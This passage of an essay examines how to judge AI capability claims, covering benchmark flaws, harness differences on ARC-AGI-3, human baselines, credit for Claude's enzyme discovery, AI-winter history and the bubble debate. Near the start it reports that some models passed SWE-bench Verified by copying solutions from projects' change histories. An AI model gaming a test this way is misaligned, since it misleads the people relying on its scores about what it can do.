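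Some of the "broken" tasks were too easy to pass, and others were unfairly hard. In 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. In about another 25%, the tests were too strict or the instructions were incomplete or misleading. A model that failed all of those could not score above 75%, yet the best one scored 80.3%, so some models must have met requirements that nobody had given them. They may have guessed well from the surrounding code or already had the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

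The rise from 23.3% to 80.3% probably reflects both real progress and some copying, and readers can't separate the two from the headline figure alone. OpenAI found the flaws only after several rounds of expert review, which someone reading an announcement could not carry out.

### The harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. A system's score depends on how far it gets and how few moves it needs compared with people. A table in OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed scores of 99.9% for the new model and 7.8% for the previous one, GPT-5.6 Sol.

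ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available.

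| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than it did at its best in the Standard harness.

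OpenAI has a decent argument that the Standard harness understates what its models can do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published five weeks before the launch, explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game afresh each turn from what remained of the record. OpenAI's products let the model keep its reasoning, so a customer may learn more from a test that does the same. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it allows a fair comparison between companies, and because it thinks a future AGI should cope with those conditions. It now publishes both scores.

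The problem is comparing scores from two different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the matching figure for Astra is 62.7%. That is still an enormous improvement. OpenAI explains in a footnote that it ran Astra with its own harness, which changes two settings, but the footnote doesn't give the lower score.

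TNW's title overstates in the other direction. When OpenAI gave Sol the same two settings in July, its score on the benchmark's public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The comparison is rough because the September figures come from different games, but the older model clearly came nowhere near 99.9%, even with a good harness. The model and the harness both mattered. TNW also reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cleared every level using a harness built by Nvidia. The 30.2% score for Opus 5 in OpenAI's table is a poor guide to what that model can do with more help.

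OpenAI reports each model's best score across all effort settings. This inflates results slightly, even when the settings make no real difference. Suppose a model's true score is 50% at each of six settings, and measurement noise has a standard deviation of two points. The best of the six results will average about 52.5%. Choices like this can easily produce small leads in a launch table.

Some figures on Astra's launch page also changed after publication. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compares archived copies of the page. Astra's score on an internal hallucination test went from 4.2% to 2% and back. The score of Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, on a set of very hard maths problems fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. Sol's score on a cybersecurity test rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, and OpenAI told Forlini that the higher figure came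 from a reasoning level that customers can't buy.

Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, described a known industry practice called "benchmaxxing", rerunning tests under different conditions to get the highest score. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that last-minute changes are normal because the model and the test set-up are still changing. The archived pages are at least as consistent with haste as with manipulation, since several figures returned to their original values and some changes favoured Anthropic. But a lead of three or four points is weak evidence that one model is better if a rival's score can move by almost ten points in an afternoon.

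### The people in the comparison

ARC Prize writes that humans can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 environments. In July, OpenAI used records of ARC Prize's tests with people to estimate that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. Both figures can be right, because the first presumably means that people have solved every game, while the second averages over individual people and counts their moves. A company whose model scores 60% could therefore cite the first figure to call it far below humans, or the second to call it better than the average person.

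The launch announcement uses another comparison, quoting Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, who says that Astra effectively reached "human parity on the benchmark" because it beat the human baseline on 96% of levels. To set that baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and took the median number of moves among those who completed each level. Astra usually needed fewer moves, at least with the Provider Adapter, and about half as many on average.

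This baseline leaves out people who failed a level, which makes it harder to beat than a typical person would be. But ARC Prize paid its testers $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each completed game, and mentions no bonus for using few moves, so testers had little reason to avoid clicking around to see what happened. Astra beat these newcomers, which is a real achievement that ARC Prize had not expected, but people who were trying to save moves might have done much better.

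Cost comparisons leave even more room for choice. ARC Prize calculates that a human tester cost about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses, and that the electricity equivalent of the tester's brain activity would cost 0.067 cents. The first figure is about 19,000 times the second, and a writer could use either as "the human cost".

A comparison group can also go out of date. ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems' forecasts with those superforecasters made in 2024. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* collects doubts that superforecasters raised in one of the Institute's surveys. AI systems now answer different questions than the humans did, so the organisers have to adjust the scores for difficulty. Many of the questions concern weather, sport or financial data, where quick access to data helps a lot.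 The organisers also test several systems every two weeks, so one might eventually beat the human score by luck.

These doubts are reasonable, even though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in raising them. The last is the same problem as picking the best of six effort settings. An announcement that AI had "beaten the superforecasters" on this benchmark would mean only that one of many systems had passed an adjusted score from 2024.

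### The demonstration

A company's video of its AI system shows that the system did something once, under conditions the company chose. OpenAI's July article opens with a sped-up recording of GPT-5.6 Sol playing one ARC-AGI-3 game in two harnesses. No leading model had got past the first level of that game with the official harness, but Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's settings. Its average score across all the public games was 38.3%, below OpenAI's own estimate for the average human tester, so someone who watched only the video might overestimate how well Sol plays with those settings.

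This is a mild case of overstatement, because OpenAI gives that average just below the video. The example is useful for explaining what the settings do, but not for estimating how much they usually help.

The launch of Astra included clips of the model using a computer, designing games and doing office work. According to a footnote, the clips are edited excerpts. Elsewhere on the page, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use that gives partial credit, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. A viewer deciding whether to give the model real work needs those two figures more than the clips, because a clip of a success would look much the same whether the model succeeded nine times in ten or one time in ten.

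The older disputes over GPT-4's percentile on the American bar exam and Google's 2023 video presenting its Gemini model are better known than these. This section gives no verdict on either, because that would require checking the original statements against the later corrections.

### Who did the work

Anthropic's announcement of 23 September 2026, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, says that the company's model, Claude, "autonomously discovered" the system with "only high-level direction from our scientists". The enzymes are reverse transcriptases, which copy RNA into DNA. Scientists first noticed CRISPR, a bacterial system they later turned into a gene-editing tool, as an odd repeating pattern in DNA.

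The technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, describes how copies of Claude searched 1.9 billion clusters of proteins and picked out a family of reverse transcriptases in large viruses that infect bacteria. The gene for each enzyme was next to a long array of repeated DNA units and a gene for a partner protein. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* adds that 950 agents worked for 21 hours, selected 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most interesting.

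Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected that his group had been studying the same system for four years. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, he describes finding the enzymes in 2022. A company he advised included them in a patent filing in 2023. His group had not published its findings, but it had used Claude for years and shared drafts and key results with it.

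This dispute contains several separate claims, and the evidence for them differs a lot.

Mestre's claim to have been first looks strong. The New York Times reviewed messages, figures and other materials that document his research, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said many people in the field knew about these systems. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system. That may well be true, since the Copenhagen group hadn't published any. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic also acknowledged that earlier research had identified the enzyme. The company's claim to novelty concerned the repeats beside the enzyme, but Mestre says his group had found those too, more than a year earlier.

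Mestre has much weaker evidence for his suspicion that Claude learned about the system from his group. He points out that the agents found a rare system very quickly and used the same 2022 dataset his group had analysed. But specialists looking for viral RNA might well choose the same dataset, and he accepts that it could be a coincidence. Anthropic denies training Claude on users' conversations and says its biologists can't see them. NDTV reports no established evidence that Anthropic used his work.

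Yoon and colleagues report that the session transcripts show Claude examining the DNA directly and recognising the unusual repeats. That is useful evidence of how the agent reached its answer, but a model whose training data contained the idea might produce a similar transcript. Someone would have to inspect Claude's training data to find out whether it contained the idea, and outsiders can't.

The word "autonomously" also needs explaining. People chose the family of enzymes, supplied five examples, set up the search and carried out the laboratory experiments. The agents wrote their own search software, and one of them noticed a pattern that nobody had told it to look for. Claude seems to have made the observation with little help, inside a project that people had designed to produce such observations. This could be true even if Mestre found the system first.

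A second Anthropic result raised the same question of credit in November. Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026) covers a search for vaults, barrel-shaped protein structures of unknown function in animal and plant cells. With Claude's help, Anthropic's researchers searched 15 billion proteins and found likely vault proteins in bacteria and their viruses. When they tested candidates in the laboratory, fifteen yielded protein they could purify, and seven of those formed vault-like particles.

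Edward Marcotte, a biochemist at the University of Texas, told reporters that the search results were unsurprising, because earlier work had already pointed to such proteins. He thought the real advance was the laboratory confirmation. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and had recently joined the project as an adviser, found the result very exciting but said it was hard to divide the credit between Claude and the company's enormous resources. The biology is still interesting, but these comments show why the result is a worse measure of what Claude can do: a well-funded team with a laboratory might have made a lot of progress with ordinary search software.

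### From the original to the headline

A claim can become stronger without anyone saying anything false. Yoon and colleagues write that their data suggest a system in which different RNAs direct the enzyme. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on social media that the company suspected the system "could represent a new gene editing mechanism". Scripps News reports that shares in gene-editing companies fell shortly after the announcement, although nobody had established what the system does. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results very interesting but said they did not demonstrate gene editing.

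Amodei's sentence is hard to call false because it includes "suspect" and "could". Whether it counts as hype depends on how much evidence a person needs before mentioning gene editing. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, but many things that resemble CRISPR in one respect will not edit genes. A reader who knows only that CRISPR won a Nobel Prize can't tell how weak this evidence is.

Journalists then have to decide which qualifications to keep. TNW admits that its launch coverage put Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8% without mentioning the harness, and that a later article repeated the claim of human parity on the same basis. Lack of time or space is a poor excuse for this. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) included both of Astra's scores in its headline on launch day. ARC Prize had published both that same day, so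 reporters only had to look beyond the company's own page.

Researchers also lose caveats when they summarise their own work. Good Judgment compared a report by the Forecasting Research Institute with the blog post that announced it. The post called superforecasters the most "bullish" group about automated forecasting because their median prediction was that AI would beat the ForecastBench human score by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. The report also explained why many forecasters doubted that beating the score would mean much, but the post left out this explanation.

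Good Judgment's complaint is a little unfair, because the post did mention that people debated the significance of the milestone. But it left out their reasoning, which was more useful than the fact that they disagreed. Knowing that the human score comes from different questions in 2024, for example, helps readers judge the result for themselves.

### When the doubt is out of date

Discounting every announcement can quickly become a mistake too, as ARC-AGI-3 shows. Before launching the benchmark, ARC Prize's researchers expected AI systems to keep needing more moves than humans, even if they learned to finish the games. At the end of July 2026 the researchers still looked right, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored below the average human tester on the public games, whichever harness OpenAI used. Five weeks later, Astra was finishing most levels in fewer moves than the human baseline. A claim of human-level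 play would have been hype in July but had good evidence behind it by September, as long as the speaker named the harness and the baseline.

So a low score needs as much scrutiny as a high one. The test on which Sol scored 7.8% kept erasing the model's reasoning, so a sceptic could not fairly cite that score as proof that language models can't learn new games. Similarly, some correct programs failed SWE-bench Verified because of its flawed questions.

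In October 2025, people claimed that GPT-5 had solved open problems from the collection left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, then withdrew the claim. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published its own results on Erdős problems. Those results would need checking before anyone could say that the withdrawn claim is now true of newer models.

OpenAI made several large claims about mathematics in 2026. In July it said GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. When it launched Astra, it announced two results about the gaps between prime numbers. For more than a decade, the strongest known result was that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently reduced the bound to 240, and OpenAI now claims 186. The second result improves a term in a bound on unusually large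 gaps, which OpenAI says had stood for more than 80 years.

OpenAI published proofs of both prime-gap results. This is much better evidence than a benchmark score, because a mathematician can check a proof without access to the model, its training data or its harness. But the account above relies on OpenAI's own statements and does not establish whether independent mathematicians have confirmed the results.

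Even when a proof is correct and new, the announcement can still exaggerate how much of the credit belongs to the model alone. OpenAI writes that Astra "helped establish" the bound of 186, which could mean anything from making a small suggestion to doing nearly all of the work. According to the New York Times article, after another OpenAI claim, a leading mathematician said he had been using the company's AI on the same problem for some time.

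### Questions to ask of an announcement

The cases suggest some questions for a reader who sees a new claim:

1. Could the model have seen the answers, and could a correct answer fail the test? (SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro)
2. Did every model in the comparison use the same harness? (Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%)
3. Which people set the human score, and what reason did they have to do well? (the ARC-AGI-3 testers)
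4. What was the average result across all the tasks, including those missing from the video? (Sol's six levels)
5. What did people choose, supply or carry out, and who was already working on the problem? (the enzymes)
6. Which qualifications appear in the original but not in the article? (ForecastBench)
7. Is the evidence behind my own doubt still current? (ARC-AGI-3 between July and September)

The questions require very different amounts of technical knowledge. Anyone who reads the footnotes can often answer the second, fourth and sixth. OpenAI needed several teams of engineers to answer the first, and part of the fifth depends on records that only Anthropic has. For those, a non-expert can only notice that the answer is missing and be less confident in the claim.

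Six of the seven questions prompt people to look for reasons to doubt, so the list might only make them more suspicious, as the short lesson on ChatGPT seems to have done with the Estonian pupils. A reminder like the one Guo and colleagues used might reduce that risk.

A proper test would give readers a mix of sound and overstated AI announcements, let half the readers use the list, and compare how well each group tells the two kinds apart, measured by d′. Without results from such a test, the list is only advice. The list came from these cases, so its fit to them is not evidence that it would help with new ones.

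## Cycles of inflated expectation and disappointment in AI

Inflated expectations can spread beyond one announcement, until funders, companies and journalists all expect the same breakthrough. AI has gone through several booms of this kind, and histories of the field usually call the slumps that followed "AI winters". People who doubt the present boom often cite these winters. But the attention AI gets, the money it attracts and what AI systems can do have not always risen and fallen together.

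### How promises work

Supporters of a new technology need money before anyone can show that it is useful, so they have to ask for it by promising future benefits. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, describe such promises as crucial to keeping a project going at this stage. There is a literature on how these promises work, including an editorial by Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*.

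Promises also turn into requirements, as Van Lente argued in *Promising technology* (1993), where one of his cases was the worldwide race for high-definition television. He returned to this idea in *Forceful Futures* (2000). Suppose a laboratory tells a ministry that it can build a translating machine within five years. Once the ministry pays, the laboratory has to work on that machine even if something more interesting turns up. A rival laboratory has to explain why it has no such project, and other governments may start one for fear of falling behind.

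Researchers call expectations "performative" because holding them can help make them true. People who expect a certain future start to act on that expectation, for example by investing, and so help bring it about (Nerlich, 2017). Even hype may therefore come true partly because enough people believed it.

People can also keep believing in a technology's promise after many failures. Pesch (2019), in *Democracy versus innovation*, writes that supporters of an unsuccessful technology blame too little money, too much legislation or a society that wasn't ready. Kornelia Konrad adds that people interpret a project's results using the same expectations the project was supposed to test. A failed prototype looks like a reason to spend more while hopes are high, but may look like proof that the idea never worked once hopes fall. This would help explain why technologies lose favour so suddenly.

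### Early promises

In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early network of simulated neurons that he developed with US Navy funding. Rosenblatt (1958) wrote that the world was about to see a machine that could perceive and identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". In practice, perceptrons learned to sort simple patterns from examples that people had labelled.

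Most leading AI researchers preferred programs that followed explicit rules. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh quotes a major 1983 textbook that gave neural networks two sentences. According to the textbook, no attempt to build a learning program from a random network had met with "any degree of success". That may have been a fair summary at the time, but it was a poor guide to the method's future, since today's language models are also networks that start out random and learn.

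Machine translation is a clearer case of sponsors withdrawing money. American agencies that wanted to read Russian documents jointly set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) in 1964 to review the research. In 1966 the committee reported that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation".

The committee had decent evidence, which *ALPAC* (Hutchins, 1996) reviews in detail. The committee assumed that people needed twice as long to read raw machine output as to read a good human translation. Each reader added to the extra reading time, but the translator was paid only once, so human translation was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers. Editing the machine's output also took time. One Air Force division needed 109 days to process a document by machine, while its outside contractors took at least 65.

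ALPAC also printed recent machine translations alongside twelve sentences from a 1954 demonstration by Georgetown University and IBM, and noted that the older ones were more readable. Hutchins calls this comparison a major flaw, since the 1954 system handled only a restricted set of sentences while the later ones faced general scientific text. He is right that the comparison is weak evidence about progress since 1954, but it does show how misleading the original demonstration had been.

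*Automatic Language Processing and Computational Linguistics*, a chapter of the National Academies' ALPAC report, puts government spending on machine translation and related subjects at about $20 million over ten years. Hutchins thinks the true figure was nearer $12–13 million, because the total included computer equipment and linguistics that had little to do with translation. He writes that the report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for some twenty years, but that people can exaggerate its effect. Georgetown's project had received no funding since 1963, and two others continued into the 1970s.

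Readers of the ALPAC report mostly remembered that machine translation had failed, but the report's front matter, as published by the National Academies, also proposed spending $2.5 to $3 million a year on research in computational linguistics. This was more than the government had spent per year on machine translation, even by ALPAC's own high figure for that spending.

### Lighthill and the disputed first winter

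Britain's best-known review of AI came out in 1973. The mathematician James Lighthill wrote it for the Science Research Council, which funded British research. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), he thought studies of factory automation had produced real gains and computers had helped psychology and neurology, but he was much more dismissive of "pure" research into AI. The published *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) includes comments from four other scientists, among them Donald Michie, who ran Britain's most important AI laboratory, in Edinburgh.

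Haigh writes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM) that the council commissioned the Lighthill report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. According to the Royal Society, Agar's *What is science for* (2020) likewise shows that the council gave Lighthill a strong steer about what it expected him to find. The decision to cut funding therefore did not rest on an independent finding that AI had failed. Lighthill may still have been right, but the decision is weak evidence of what AI systems could do.

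According to many histories, the report caused a collapse in Britain and made American funders more sceptical, and a first AI winter lasted from 1974 to 1980. Haigh doubts this. American military funding did become stricter, but he points to a 1973 law that barred the Pentagon's research agency from paying for work without a direct military use. Congress passed the law because it feared the military had too much influence over universities.

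Haigh also looked for signs that the field shrank, but found signs of growth instead. SIGART, the AI group of the main American computing society, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, or about 23% a year. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became more common in books. He suggests that the slowdown hit a few famous laboratories hardest, and that people from those laboratories wrote most of the memoirs.

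The membership figures show that interest in AI grew quickly during the supposed winter, which is good evidence against a general retreat from AI. They don't measure money, so they can't rule out a funding slump, and some funding did fall. Haigh doesn't claim that the technology was doing well in these years. AI researchers kept finding that their central problems were mathematically hard, and progress was slow.

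### Expert systems

Haigh has no doubt that the second winter happened. It followed a boom in expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist by applying hundreds of rules. To build one, a knowledge engineer interviewed specialists, wrote rules from what they said, tested the rules on sample cases and went back to the specialists whenever the program made a mistake. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor most associated with the method, claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional's decisions.

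The expert system XCON worked out how to configure orders for the computer manufacturer DEC. It started with 480 rules, and DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved the company more than $40 million a year.

Governments then joined in, much as van Lente's account would suggest. Japan launched its Fifth Generation project, which aimed in part to let people use computers in ordinary language. Feigenbaum campaigned successfully to present the project as a threat to the American economy, so the United States came to treat matching Japan's promise as a requirement. Britain and Europe started their own programmes. An American industrial consortium put more than $500 million into Cyc, an attempt to write down everyday knowledge as rules. In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency began its Strategic Computing Initiative, with a self-driving military vehicle as one of its tests.

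At a conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale described a possible future in which autonomous vehicles don't work, Japan gives up on its computing project, AI start-ups close and researchers rename their projects to avoid the words "artificial intelligence". He said some people called this scenario the "AI Winter". Haigh writes that by the end of the decade it was happening just as McDermott had described. McDermott deserves credit for the warning, though he had called the scenario a worst case and thought it unlikely.

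The Pentagon abandoned its vehicle at the end of 1987. *Comments on Martin Lam's article* quotes a July 1990 Wall Street Journal article that reported "Big Cutbacks" in the American AI industry. Haigh blames maintenance for much of the commercial collapse. Companies had bought software to replace scarce experts, then had to hire other experts to maintain it. By 1989, DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems.

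Even at $200,000 each, those 59 people would have cost DEC about $12 million a year, well below the savings it claimed. If DEC's figure was roughly right, XCON worked and paid for itself. But most companies had nothing as valuable to automate, or couldn't find the staff. So claims about what a good expert system could do were less inflated than claims about how many firms could use one. Relational databases, which store information in linked tables, began at about the same time with equally bold promises and became a very successful industry.

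The slump was long by some measures, and by 2010 books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak. But researchers kept developing neural networks under names that carried less stigma, such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition", and that work led to the deep learning of the 2010s. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily while the American industry shrank. Someone who judged AI by how well expert systems companies were doing would have missed the neural network research, which mattered most later.

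### Watson and driverless cars

Two AI disappointments of the 2010s turned out differently. IBM promoted Watson for Oncology as a system to help doctors choose cancer treatments. It never became a standard tool, and IBM sold its health-data business in 2022. Several companies also promised driverless cars by about 2020. Most missed their dates and some gave up, but Waymo, a sister company of Google, now carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities.

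A sceptic in 2021 could fairly have said that both promises had failed. The date predicted for driverless cars was badly wrong, but the capability was real, so anyone who concluded from the missed dates that the technology would never work was also mistaken.

### The Gartner hype cycle

The consultancy Gartner sells a general version of this cycle, the "hype cycle", which plots expectations of a technology over time. *Machine learning, blockchain reaching peak hype* (Bushell-Embling, 2016) lists its stages as a "peak of inflated expectations", a "trough of disillusionment", a "slope of enlightenment" and a "plateau of productivity". Gartner places current technologies along the curve every year and tells clients that the method shows how a technology "will evolve over time", which makes it a forecast as well as a description.

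In 2016, Gartner put machine learning at the peak of its hype cycle. A trough should have followed, but within a few years language models had brought machine learning far more attention than it had in 2016. A defender of the hype cycle could answer that chatbots are a new technology with their own curve, but if defenders can start a new curve whenever this happens, it is hard to see what result would count against the model.

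The curve also has no units. Its vertical axis shows expectations, with no indication of whose they are or how to measure them. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, tried to supply some measurements. They examined 46 technologies in Gartner's reports on energy technologies from 2003 to 2009 and tested three more closely: tidal power, solar panels and a cleaner way of burning coal. They then compared Gartner's method with counts of news articles and internet searches. They were strongly critical and urged Gartner to base its placements on an explicit mathematical model.

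Three technologies from one industry are a small sample, but Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, later looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own databases and also found inconsistencies. They objected to Gartner's fixed sequence rather than to the idea of hype, and thought researchers could still study peaks, disappointments and recoveries within existing models of how technologies age.

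A fixed sequence of peak, trough and recovery does not fit every technology. Some useful technologies may never go through a trough, and some that reach it never recover. These exceptions are easy to overlook in hindsight, because people tend to draw the curve for technologies that became famous, and they choose where the peak was once they know what came next.

Chance alone often produces a peak, a trough and a recovery. If ten different numbers, one for each year of attention to a technology, are shuffled, about 63% of the possible orders reach their maximum after the first year, fall, and later rise at least once. A historian who counts any such sequence as a hype cycle will therefore find hype cycles in random data. To test the model properly, researchers would have to decide in advance what to measure and how large a fall counts, and include technologies that disappeared.

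Even a real drop in expectations may have little to do with the technology. *Biomass boom or bubble* (2016) traces two rounds of hype and disappointment, from the late 1970s onwards, over a method of turning plant matter into gas for energy. Expectations changed mainly in response to outside circumstances and less in response to technical progress.

### GPT-5 and the measured trend

The reception of GPT-5 shows how far attention and capability can diverge. Many people were disappointed when OpenAI released the model in August 2025, and some took it as a sign that progress was running out. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, points to a different conclusion. The figures below are from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra.

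| Model | Date | Score on the index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

The best score rose by 17 points in the 13 months from GPT-5 to Astra, or about 16 points a year. Epoch AI puts the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year, so the scores show no sign of a slowdown after GPT-5.

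The table also suggests why people were disappointed. GPT-5 scored about 24 points higher than GPT-4, but o1 had achieved two thirds of that gain eight months earlier. Someone who had used nothing since GPT-4 should have noticed a large improvement, but someone who had kept up with each release saw a modest one, when the name GPT-5 had led them to expect another leap like the one to GPT-4. This kind of disappointment depends on how a company divides its progress into releases, so forecasters should give it little weight.

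The index is affected by some of the leaked answers and faulty tests in its benchmarks, and a one-point gain does not correspond to a fixed improvement in ordinary work. If GPT-5 disappointed someone because it did not help with their job, a rise in the index would not prove them wrong. But those who concluded in August 2025 that measured progress was stalling turned out to be mistaken.

### The argument over an AI bubble

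The case that AI is in an investment bubble rests on spending having grown faster than returns. According to Tom's Hardware (2026), Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, 77% more than in 2025. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that the share of large companies expanding their use of AI agents had risen from 27% to 40% in a year, but the share of companies reporting any effect on their operating profit had stayed at 37%.

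Customers' rapidly growing spending on AI is evidence against a bubble. Sherwood News (2026) put OpenAI's annualised revenue at over $20 billion in 2025, and The Business Times (August 2026) reported over $40 billion. This demand is real, but revenue can double and still fall short of what investors need. Record sales of AI chips are weaker evidence, because they are largely the same spending that worries sceptics.

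If share prices do fall sharply, many people will probably say that AI was overhyped all along. A simple formula for the value of a share shows why that wouldn't follow:

value = next year's profit / (r − g)

Here r is the yearly return that investors demand and g is the yearly profit growth they expect. Suppose investors expect a profit of $10 a share, demand 9% and expect growth of 5%. The share is worth 10 / (0.09 − 0.05), or $250. If a competitor then releases an equally good model at a much lower price, and investors cut their growth forecast to 3%, the share is worth about $167. That is a third less, though AI systems can do everything they could do the day before. A rise in interest rates could have a similar effect by raising r.

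A crash would be some evidence about AI capability if it began because customers tried the products and stopped paying for them. But the systems might have failed at the work or, like expert systems, worked but cost too much to maintain. Rising company valuations are also ambiguous evidence, since investors may be paying for an expected monopoly rather than for what a company's models can already do.

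A crash in AI investment could slow later progress even if nobody had overstated what existing models could do, because companies pay for the chips and data centres that train new models partly with investors' money. A forecaster who extends the capability trend to 2030 is therefore also assuming that funding will continue.

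## Whether non-experts can tell overstated claims from sound ones

Most people can't inspect a benchmark or a company's code. They judge claims about AI from announcements, news articles and advertisements, and some then spend money based on those judgements. Discrimination, the d′ described earlier, measures how well they tell overstated claims from sound ones.

### What a proper test would need

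A researcher first needs a set of AI claims sorted into sound and overstated. They could sort them using the definition in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024), which counts as AI hype any claim about performance, capability or how a system works that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. Empirical support means well-designed, reproducible research, results that hold outside the original experiment, and precise wording. By this strict standard, a company that honestly reports a result nobody else can reproduce would be hyping it.

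Writing a sound and an overstated version of each claim would make the comparison fairer. "Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, both with the Standard harness" is sound. "Astra scored 99.9% and Sol scored 7.8%" also uses real scores, but it is overstated because it omits that they came from different harnesses. If half the participants see one version and half see the other, a difference in belief can't come from the topic or the company's name. Several experts should independently sort the claims into sound and overstated, and the researcher should drop any they disagree about.

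Participants would also take an AI literacy test with right and wrong answers, preferably one better than GLAT at separating well-informed people from very well-informed ones. They would need to take a general-knowledge quiz too, because Tully and colleagues found that scores on such a quiz overlapped a lot with scores on their AI test.

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) describes a suitable procedure for having non-experts judge claims. Nearly 1,200 Americans each rated 20 statements, in random order, from "definitely false" to "definitely true". The statements were news headlines and trivia, but the same procedure would work for claims about AI.

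Twenty claims are too few to score one person accurately. Someone who believes 70% of sound claims and 40% of overstated ones has a true d′ of about 0.78. With ten claims of each kind, the measured d′ has a standard error of about 0.58, so one person's score is mostly noise. Suppose people's true d′ varies with a standard deviation of 0.4, which is a guess, and the literacy test is as reliable as GLAT. A true correlation of 0.3 between literacy and d′ would then appear as only about 0.15, and a researcher would need about 330 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. An ordinary online experiment can easily afford that many.

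### The nearest thing to a test

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes the closest study, a July 2026 survey of 5,154 American adults. Respondents judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate and got 48% right on average.

A score of 48% could mean that people did no better than chance, or that their judgement was decent, depending on how the answers were scored. If half the statements were accurate and everyone had to answer, it would mean that people accepted inaccurate statements slightly more often than accurate ones, and d′ would be just below zero. If people could say "don't know" and the researchers counted this as wrong, their judgement could be better than the score suggests. Someone who gets 48% right and 20% wrong and says "don't know" to the rest is right on 71% of the statements they answer. The university's announcement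 doesn't list the statements or explain the scoring, so either reading is possible.

The comparison between groups is more informative, since everyone answered the same questions. Daily users averaged 49%, almost the same as everyone else, but 82% of them said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. Katherine Ognyanova, a co-author, says that use appears to increase confidence much faster than knowledge. Confident people may instead use AI more, but the result agrees with the student surveys described earlier, in which frequent users did not score higher on tests.

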